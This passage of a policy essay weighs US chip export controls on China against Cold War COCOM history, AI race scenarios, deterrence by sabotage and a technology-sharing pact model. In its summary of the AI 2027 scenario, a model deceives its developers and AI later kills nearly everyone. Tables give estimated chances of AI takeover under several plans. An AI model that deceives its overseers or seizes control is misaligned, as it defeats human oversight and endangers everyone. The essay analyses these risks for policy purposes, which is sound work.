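It is also hard to tell whether the controls made the two sides more hostile, because hostility shaped the controls. Western governments tightened them after the Korean War broke out and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and loosened them when relations improved. Controls on China followed the same pattern. After the Korean War began, COCOM restricted exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. When the United States later wanted China as a partner against the Soviet Union, the value of approved American export licences for China rose from under $375 million in 1980 to $5.5 billion in 1985, according to Phenomenal World.

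Soviet leaders resented the embargo, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev called many of the remaining bans "utterly ridiculous". But the Soviet Union still made arms agreements while COCOM was in force. It agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, and in 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty to scrap a whole class of nuclear missiles. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to combine chip controls with agreements on AI safety, but it does not show that doing so would be easy. The United States and the Soviet Union reached those agreements after frightening crises, and they had satellites that could count missile launchers.

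### Did being behind lead to more accident risk?

Nuclear early warning is the closest Soviet parallel to an AI developer that deploys an unsafe system because it is behind. The CIA said slow computers and poor data storage would limit Soviet missile defence and large real-time command systems. A government with weak warning computers might accept more false alarms, or automate decisions that people should make.

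On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system that had entered service only the year before reported five incoming American missiles. It had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors so. The immature system had come close to causing a disaster, and pressure to match American warning satellites may have rushed it into service.

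But the United States also had serious false alarms, despite its better computers. In November 1979 its warning centre displayed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the live system, and in June 1980 a faulty chip caused another false alarm.

Soviet fear of falling behind may have been more dangerous than poor equipment, because a leadership that believes it is becoming defenceless is more likely to mistake a military exercise for an attack. In the early 1980s the KGB searched worldwide for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. A declassified American intelligence review from 1990 describes a KGB computer model that rated Soviet power as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials considered 60 percent safe, but by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 percent.

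The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that entered service in 1985 and could order a nuclear counterattack if an enemy had killed the Soviet leaders. Soviet planners built it because they feared that American missiles could destroy the leadership within minutes, not because they lacked Western computers. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, since leaders who knew that retaliation was certain had less need to act on an unconfirmed warning.

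The evidence that COCOM itself increased accident risk is weak. Western governments would have been unlikely to sell Moscow missile-warning computers even without a common embargo, and most of the Soviet lag had domestic causes. There is a stronger case that military and technological inferiority in general made Soviet leaders more fearful, and that this fear made an accidental war more likely.

Stealing technology also exposed the Soviet Union to sabotage. After the United States learned from the Farewell papers what the KGB was looking for, it arranged for the KGB to obtain sabotaged equipment and faulty designs. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, later claimed that sabotaged software had caused a huge pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982, but nobody has confirmed this. A country that relies on stolen technology can't ask the supplier how it works or be sure that the technology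 is safe. If American companies fed false answers to Chinese developers who copied their models, they might both slow those developers down and make the Chinese systems less reliable.

### What carries over to China

American controls on China have grown well beyond the chips they first covered, much as Western controls on the Soviet Union spread to more goods. Soviet soldiers invaded Afghanistan partly in trucks from a factory with Western equipment, and Washington then pressed its allies to restrict even personal computers, which anyone could buy in shops.

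China is far more important to the world economy than the Soviet Union was. Trade with the Soviet bloc made up at most 10 percent of COCOM members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so their governments have far more to lose from a dispute. China can also retaliate by withholding rare earths, whereas the Soviet Union had little that the West could not buy elsewhere, apart from its growing gas exports to Europe.

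Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones at using the technology they obtain. In one Soviet chemical plant, managers made the British supplier rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify using both hands and turning it three times. Chinese companies, by contrast, have absorbed foreign technology and become world leaders in solar panels and batteries. Hoover Institution researchers argue that organisational problems like the Soviet Union's also hold back Chinese innovation. That may be true of some state projects, but the argument fits AI poorly, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones.

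Export controls are more effective against China in one respect, because its AI development is commercial. Soviet ministries could reserve scarce computers for weapons and leave civilian users without them. The most capable Chinese AI models come from companies that also have to serve paying customers, so a chip shortage directly affects the developers that the controls are meant to slow. Beijing could change this by assigning chips to a few favoured developers, as Moscow did with computers.

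Allied unity is weaker than it was under COCOM, and even then it was fragile. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying products that used American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the ban, and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend". The United States now bargains with each allied government separately. China used the delay between American and allied rules to stockpile Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines.

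The United States does have one advantage it lacked against Moscow. So few firms can make the most advanced chips and lithography machines that Washington needs help from only a handful of governments. A new version of COCOM would give these governments common rules, but Lind and Mastanduno advise against one. They think that a formal committee would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides openly, and that some might refuse to join.

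A committee might also be too slow for AI. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, a Harvard researcher's article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says governments need at least two years to agree on a new export control internationally. COCOM could work at that pace because weapons took many years to develop and stayed in service for decades. The American lead in AI models is only four to eight months, so a rule that took two years to negotiate would take effect after Chinese developers had matched the models that prompted it. Slow negotiation is less of a problem for controls on lithography machines, because China will probably need many years to replace the machines.

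## Using scenario forecasts of the Chinese response

The Soviet record can't show how China would react if AI began improving itself within months, because nothing like that has happened before. Forecasters explore such cases by writing scenarios, or detailed stories of how events might unfold. A scenario tests whether each step gives the people in it a believable reason to take the next. The AI Futures Project calls this "scenario scrutiny", and argues that most AI policy proposals fall apart once someone tries to write a plausible story in which they succeed, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

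A coherent scenario can still be unlikely, because added detail makes it more convincing but less probable. If a scenario has five steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a 17 percent chance of happening.

A reader judging chip denial would want two scenarios that differ only in whether China gets chips. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 come closest, but in the favourable one the United States also blocks distillation and speeds up the use of AI in democracies, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of chips.

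### How a chip shortage leads to theft in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI to speed up AI research. Export controls leave its Chinese rival, DeepCent, short of chips. By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute. Its leaders decide they are losing and make Chinese companies pool their researchers and chips under DeepCent, with most new chips going to one huge site at a nuclear power station.

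In the scenario, China offsets much of its compute shortage by pooling what it has under DeepCent. By August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's compute and China has 10 percent, a ratio of 7 to 1. But American companies compete with one another, so the leading one, OpenBrain, has only 20 percent of the world's compute. DeepCent has nearly all of China's, so OpenBrain's advantage over it is only about 2 to 1.

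DeepCent still lacks OpenBrain's methods, so in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (parameters) of one of OpenBrain's best models. By October DeepCent is about two months behind OpenBrain.

OpenBrain's researchers then find signs that their newest model is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee keeps using it for fear of losing the lead, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee goes back to an older model and builds safer ones. Two months is little time for that, so the president moves other American companies' compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent, and its advantage over DeepCent from about twofold to fivefold.

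The chip controls are in force in both endings, so they can't explain why the committee chooses caution in only one. The story supports the narrower claim that OpenBrain would give up more by being cautious if China had more chips. It also suggests that merging American projects could widen the gap between the top developers more than tighter chip controls would.

The theft succeeds only because OpenBrain cannot protect its weights from a determined government. If it could, DeepCent would have to rely more on its own research, and the chip shortage would hold it back longer.

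China's response also depends on what it knows about its position. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests that if both governments knew the United States was on track to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might give up, attack American data centres or seek a deal. In *AI 2027*, Chinese hawks also propose blockading or invading Taiwan to cut off American chip supplies, though China does not invade. Export controls make a blockade or invasion less damaging to China, because it loses less from a halt in TSMC's production if it already can't buy the company's best chips.

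### Comparing the story with events

| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026 | ChinaTalk estimated 14 percent early that year, and Epoch AI's figures are lower |
| Beijing pools Chinese companies' chips in mid-2026 | It has not tried to |
| OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | The real gap between leading companies in 2025 was about 0 to 2 months |
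| China steals an American model's weights in February 2027 | Not yet due |

The fact that China has not yet pooled its chips is only weak evidence against the scenario, because events in general have been running late. In April 2026 the group's executive director, Kokotajlo (2026), estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that events were moving at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Hamamoto reports that by August the group's estimate was 70 to 90 percent. At that pace, pooling would be due between about September 2026 and January 2027, and the theft between spring and late autumn 2027. If Beijing has still not pooled its chips by the middle of 2027, the slower pace will no longer explain the delay, and the forecast will look wrong.

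The close race among American companies is a more serious problem for the argument that denying China chips gives developers time to be cautious. Greenblatt (2025), an AI safety researcher, sorts plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much time they allow. In one, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In another, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months to work on safety. A company less than two months ahead of its nearest American rival can't use a lead of four to eight months over China this way unless that rival slows down as well.

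### What a lead is worth in the 2026 scenarios

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action rather than forecasting one. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down AI development and inspect each other's data centres, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios in *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

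Another author, Eli Lifland, estimated how this plan and its alternatives would turn out if the United States tried each one starting in early 2029. The table uses the figures that Hamamoto reports. "Takeoff" here means the period between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over.

| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal with China | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
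| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation, with measures such as export controls | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends some of its lead | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

On these figures, moving from a race to regulation backed by a lead cuts the risk by 20 points, and moving to a deal cuts it by 47. If chip denial makes regulation more likely and a deal less likely, and the United States would otherwise race, then to avoid raising the risk, denial has to add about 2.4 points to the chance of regulation for every point it takes off the chance of a deal.

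The numbers are too uncertain to settle the question. Lifland is "very much not confident" in them, and the authors' estimates of takeover risk under Plan D range from 45 to 90 percent, a wider spread than the gap between Plans B and D in the table.

In August the group published *How to pace the US frontier*, which describes ways to slow American companies without waiting for a deal. One is a safety-case regime, in which outside assessors with access to a company estimate the danger of its next steps and the government caps the risk it may take. The group's example starts from the figures Gan borrowed, an 18-month takeoff at full speed with a 75 percent chance of AI takeover. In that example, the regime might reduce the chance to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

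The group converts the 40 percent to an average risk of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. Over 18 months that gives 1 − 0.99^54, or 42 percent. But the regime is supposed to lengthen takeoff, and if it added a year, the same monthly risk would give 60 percent. Keeping the total at 40 percent would require a cap nearer 0.6 percent a month. The August example is also more optimistic than Lifland's 55 percent for domestic regulation.

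Much depends on the size of the American lead, which the AI Futures Project puts at four to eight months. But, as in Gan's model of a leader and a follower, the group expects that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. If weak security lets China steal American models, a faster American race may give both countries superhuman AI at nearly the same time. The group argues that slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States further ahead when it matters most.

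### Whether denial makes a deal more likely

The scenarios' forecasters disagree about chip controls, according to *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for their group. A larger American lead could leave more time for safety. It could also make China more willing to make a deal, since China would expect to lose a race, but make Washington less willing, since it would expect to win. Whether the controls make a deal more likely therefore depends on which country is reluctant.

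Alexander uses part of this reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), where he says an "enforced tie" would favour China if it is losing. Some readers doubt that the terms would amount to a tie. In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports one reader's view that Beijing might accept equality in AI but never a deal that enshrined American superiority. Mowshowitz thinks agreement would be hard to reach, but adds that similar deals have often looked impossible until governments signed them.

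Marsh argues that chip controls encourage smuggling, which makes a later agreement harder to verify. *Introducing Plan A* forecasts that inspectors would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become decisive. ChinaTalk's median estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was already about 2.3 percent of the world's compute in early 2026. Inspectors would find many of these chips in large data centres, but more smuggling would leave less room for error.

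Marsh considers controls on chipmaking equipment somewhat more promising, because they delay Chinese chip production instead of encouraging it. Hamamoto reports that by September 2026 the group had become more definite about policy, and its summary for policymakers recommended enforcing the existing export controls.

### When a state that fears losing turns to sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy", a March 2025 paper, offers a theory of deterrence rather than a story with dates. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* sets out the paper's central argument. A state that rushes to build superintelligence could lose control of it, which would endanger every country, or keep control and be able to threaten its rivals' survival. Rivals therefore have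 a reason to sabotage the project in either case.

The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could start with secretly spoiling a training run and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The paper argues that this threat already restrains the leading AI powers, because large AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

If so, even a large lead in chips would not guarantee the United States time to finish building superintelligence, because China could interrupt the work. Denying China chips might also make an attack more likely, since a China with little hope of catching up might see sabotage as its only chance. But if sabotage is hard, or American retaliation would be too damaging, China can't credibly threaten it, and a chip shortage leaves China with fewer ways to respond. The paper supports chip controls mainly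 to keep AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, a purpose that doesn't require holding China back.

Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing. Marsh points out that data centres secure enough to stop theft would also hide American progress. Better security would protect the lead that export controls are meant to create, but could make Beijing more likely to assume the worst and act on it.

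In Plan B of *AI 2040*, the United States is the one that attacks, sabotaging Chinese AI to gain time for safety. The conflict moves from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, and by 2031 advisers are pressing the president either to hand control to AI or to escalate towards war. China's known responses to the real chip controls have been much milder, mainly trade restrictions and support for its own chipmakers. Those responses are little evidence of what China would do if it believed superintelligence was months away.

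War games could test these reactions better than a single author's story, because organisers can repeat the same shortage with different players. The AI Futures Project offers a tabletop exercise of this kind. For the games to be useful for chip policy, organisers would need to vary China's chip supply between them and publish how often the Chinese team chose theft, sabotage or negotiation. Even then, Chinese leaders might act differently from the players.

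### Do such scenarios feed the race?

Critics say that many readers took *AI 2027* as a warning about China rather than about unsafe AI. Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read it. When asked about pausing AI, he worried that China would not pause too. But Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech two months before the scenario appeared, so reading it probably did not create his view.

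Wang's messages were mixed. Transformer reports that he bought a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War" weeks before "Superintelligence Strategy" warned against a bid for dominance.

Richard Ngo helped the AI Futures Project improve *AI 2040* but objected to presenting the future as a race with China. According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied that people in Washington already think and talk this way. Mowshowitz dislikes the framing but agrees that a plan that ignored it would seem unrealistic. This is a fair defence of a proposal for ending the race, but a weaker defence of a forecast that readers may remember mainly for its Chinese spies.

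Séb Krier, a commentator on AI policy, argues that the scenario format locks in assumptions and gives too little attention to Taiwan and how a deal with China would work. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that he seriously misrepresents the plan, which it says is designed to learn by trial and error. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that describing inspections in detail does not explain why either government would keep accepting them as leaders change and the balance of power shifts.

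There is less sign that *AI 2027* alarmed the Chinese public. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, which covers the first few days after publication, found that many Chinese reports left out the race with the United States and concentrated on the technology. The coverage often softened or omitted references to DeepCent and Chinese espionage. Chinese officials could still have read the original, including its account of Washington's plans.

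## Comparing denial, limited sales and conditional access over time

The US government has to choose a chip policy before it knows how China will respond. Its four main options are to deny China chips strictly, to sell it older ones, to let it rent computing power that American officials can monitor and cut off, and to supply chips in return for restraint that inspectors can verify. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, contrasts robust enforcement with a transactional approach to China, and describes a middle path as more likely than either.

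### Tight denial

The case for tight denial is strongest if dangerous AI arrives soon. China would be short of chips in the years that matter most, and American companies could slow down without losing their lead. But Chatham House describes the aim of the existing controls as giving the United States more time to advance its own AI, which is different from giving it time for safety work.

Denial's main weakness is that it stops working once Chinese factories can supply Chinese developers. It also has to close every route to compute at once. By ChinaTalk's figures, China would still have had 84 percent of the compute it had in early 2026 without legally buying any foreign chips.

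### Selling older chips

Supporters of limited sales want to keep Chinese developers on American technology. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, a response to the April 2025 ban on the H20 by the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that denial gives Chinese chipmakers both a motive and a market, and costs American firms revenue they need to develop their next products. Nvidia put its loss from the H20 ban at $5.5 billion. ITIF would keep the controls on chipmaking machines, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

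These are mostly commercial arguments. The safety argument is that sales preserve some leverage and that Beijing may see them as less hostile. ITIF also cited as evidence analysts who expected Huawei's next Ascend chips to match Nvidia's H100, but even the newer 950DT falls well short of it.

Limited sales also depend on Beijing allowing the purchases. Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Reuters reports that Beijing then withheld approval for large imports, which left about 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. That is equal to a fifth of China's total compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk. Several large internet companies received only about 10,000 each, although Chinese demand for computing power was growing. The offer therefore did little to keep China dependent on American chips, and it would have narrowed the American lead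 if Beijing had accepted it in full.

### Renting out computing power

Renting lets Chinese developers use chips without owning them. In the best case, cloud providers report who is using large clusters, and Washington can end the service within days if a customer becomes dangerous. ChinaTalk puts rented chips at over a third of China's compute. They are the only part of that compute that the United States could take away from developers already using it, so a complete ban on renting would give up that leverage.

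Chatham House recommends several layers of control because evading all of them is harder than evading one. It suggests limits on the computing power available for training, checks on who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and restrictions on what customers can ask a model to do and at what scale.

The US government had built little of this by late 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a US agency was still studying in August how Chinese companies legally rented chips abroad. Parekh (2026), a newsletter writer, defends renting chips through Malaysia as largely a system that the US government chose, for good reasons. But BIS (2026), in announcing the November rule on rented computing, presented such arrangements as a way around the limits on shipping chips, not as a tool for supervising Chinese developers.

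Suppliers can also restrict renting. Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers that month to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

The main weakness of renting is that customers keep what they have made after the service ends. A developer can download a finished model's parameters and run the model on Huawei's chips. So officials would have to spot a dangerous training run before it ended, but a provider can count a customer's chips more easily than it can tell what they are computing. Beijing also has good reason to avoid relying on a service that Washington can switch off.

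### Chips in return for restraint

Under the fourth policy, Washington would ask Beijing for something that reduces danger directly, such as a limit on the largest training runs. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact of this kind, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

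In their model, two states research AI. Each discovery brings immediate benefits and has some chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. The pact has three terms:

- The laggard does no research of its own.
- Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.
- If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

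The leader is then sure to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. Only one state does research, so the expected number of accidents per period is half what it would be if both raced.

Each side keeps the pact only if it prefers the pact to a race, and that preference depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing is worth −4. A leader that shares a discovery loses half of the discovery's value, or 0.45 per period.

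| Gap, in discoveries | Laggard's choice | Leader's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Races | Would share |
| 2 | Accepts the pact | Shares |
| 3 or more | Would accept | Refuses to share |

A pact is possible at a gap of two, because at a gap of one the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and at three or more the leader has too little to fear from a race. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when discoveries have fairly large immediate benefits and the stakes of the race are high. If the benefits are small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race. If they are very large, no pact is possible at any gap.

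High stakes can make this pact easier to reach, whereas in the Armstrong model they make the race more dangerous. In the example, if the penalty for losing is only 1 per period, the laggard accepts the pact whatever the size of the gap, but the leader never shares because it has less to lose from a race.

Paying the laggard to stop racing can fail even where sharing technology works. Payments do not help the laggard keep up, so the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard foresees this and resumes racing before it falls that far behind. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until neither side has a reason to begin the deal. Sharing technology avoids the problem because the laggard stays close enough to race if the leader breaks the deal.

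Stafford and Trager count a decision not to restrict exports as a form of sharing, so the United States could offer a steady supply of chips as its side of a pact. They suggest that a leader might share all its research up to a certain date. The equivalent for chips would be to sell China chips released at least a fixed number of years earlier, as long as inspectors confirmed that Beijing was keeping its promises. Rented access is more like a payment, because the leader can stop it once the laggard is too far behind to respond.

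The pact can survive some cheating. Stafford and Trager find cases in which it holds even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is researching in secret, mainly when transformative AI is far away or accidents are costly. It can also hold if the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, as long as the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule. In both versions, at least one side can check on the other.

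The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is a historical example of conditional access. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of nuclear weapons, and countries without them objected. Some of these countries could probably have built a bomb within a decade, so Washington and Moscow added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries are now able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

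The treaty is imperfect evidence for the model. Some historians deny that it traded technology for restraint, and several studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Chips pose a similar problem because the same processors can serve ordinary customers or train the system the pact forbids.

China is also much stronger than most countries that gave up nuclear weapons. The pact would require it to let the United States reach transformative AI first, which Beijing might never accept. The Soviet Union agreed to limit its long-range missiles in 1972, after it had roughly matched the American arsenal. Stafford and Trager's pact does not restrain American developers, which a pact between equals would have to do.

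Denial could also make a pact harder to reach. If it widens the gap at first, Washington may see no need to offer anything, and if Chinese factories later close the gap, Beijing may see no reason to accept an offer.

### A calculation with two periods

Under the Δ/e rule, the leader's safety equals its lead (Δ) divided by the laggard's enmity (e). The rule shows why timing matters. The numbers here are illustrations, not estimates. "Early" means while China still depends on foreign chips, and "late" means after it becomes self-sufficient.

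Without controls, the lead is 0.30 and enmity is 0.60 in both periods, so safety is 0.50 and the risk of disaster is 0.50. Controls raise the early lead to 0.45 and enmity to 0.75, and the risk falls to 0.40. In the late period, the chip industry that China built in response reduces the lead to 0.20. Enmity stays at 0.75, and the risk rises to 0.73.

If p is the chance that dangerous AI arrives early, then:

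- risk with controls = 0.40 × p + 0.73 × (1 − p)

This equals 0.50 when p is about 0.70. Controls remove 0.10 of risk early and add 0.23 late, so they reduce overall risk only if early arrival is more than twice as likely as late arrival. The table shows how the break-even value of p changes under other assumptions, with the early risk without controls held at 0.50.

| Assumption | Early risk with controls | Late risk with controls | Late risk without controls | Break-even chance of early arrival |
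|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main illustration | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Enmity stays at 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Controls do not speed up Chinese chip-making | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| China catches up as much without controls | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

If enmity stays at 0.60 and China would have caught up anyway, controls help early and do no harm later. But the early benefit disappears if American companies race one another instead of using the lead for safety. In the main illustration, controls would then have no net benefit, no matter how soon dangerous AI arrived.

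The early period may last beyond 2030. In the earlier projection of chip supplies, China still had less compute at the end of 2030 under denial than under continued sales. If Chinese chip output then doubled every year, and continued sales kept it a fifth lower than it would be under denial, China's total compute under denial would overtake its total under continued sales in 2033.

### When dangerous AI might arrive

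Many prominent forecasts of AGI fall within that early period. In 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis defines AGI as human-level ability across a broad range of mental tasks. In November, his co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimated a 65 percent chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg.

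Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. One reason was that Claude led more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Another was that AI had solved famous math problems by trying many approaches and combining ideas from different fields, and Patel thinks AI research rewards the same skills.

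Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI can keep speeding up AI research for long without more chips. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent.

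These forecasts cover different events, and none gives the exact probability used in the calculation, but they show how much the choice depends on timing. Erdil's 20 percent is well below every break-even in the table, and a median of 2040 suggests less than an even chance by 2033. Kokotajlo's estimate is above 0.40 even if the early period ends in 2028, but may not reach 0.70. Someone as confident as Patel about 2030 could favour denial even in the main illustration.

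The record of recent forecasts is a reason to take the early dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that expert forecasters and AI researchers had expected too little, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Events that company leaders expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Extending Hassabis's forecast by the same factor would put AGI two to nine years away, though Todd's rule comes from much shorter forecasts.

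The early arrival of superintelligence would not by itself justify denying China chips. Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo agree the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. The calculation does not include any effect on the chance of a treaty.

Theft could also erase the early lead. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he argues that companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligent system, and American companies could no longer risk slowing down. In the illustration, a theft that cut the early lead from 0.45 to 0.15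 would double the early risk from 0.40 to 0.80.

### Common errors

In the main illustration, controls reduce the risk from 0.50 to 0.40 in the early period, but if early and late arrival are equally likely, the average risk with controls is 0.57. Supporters of denial sometimes count only the early period, which makes controls look like an improvement. Critics make the opposite error when they point to China's eventual self-sufficiency and ignore what could happen before then.

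Assuming that enmity stays fixed can reverse the conclusion about whether controls reduce risk. Suppose the chance of early arrival is 55 percent. Controls cut the risk from 0.50 to 0.44 if enmity stays at 0.60, but raise it to 0.55 if enmity rises to 0.75. China's behaviour so far gives little evidence of so large a rise. Enmity could also fall. If an agreement reduced it from 0.60 to 0.45 while the lead stayed at 0.30, the risk would be 0.33, which is lower than under denial even in the early period.

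Washington cannot easily undo a concession. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong reached Chinese data centres, a later ban would stop new deliveries but leave those chips running for years. Denial is also hard to undo, because Beijing can limit imports of chips that Washington allows to be sold, as it has with the H200.
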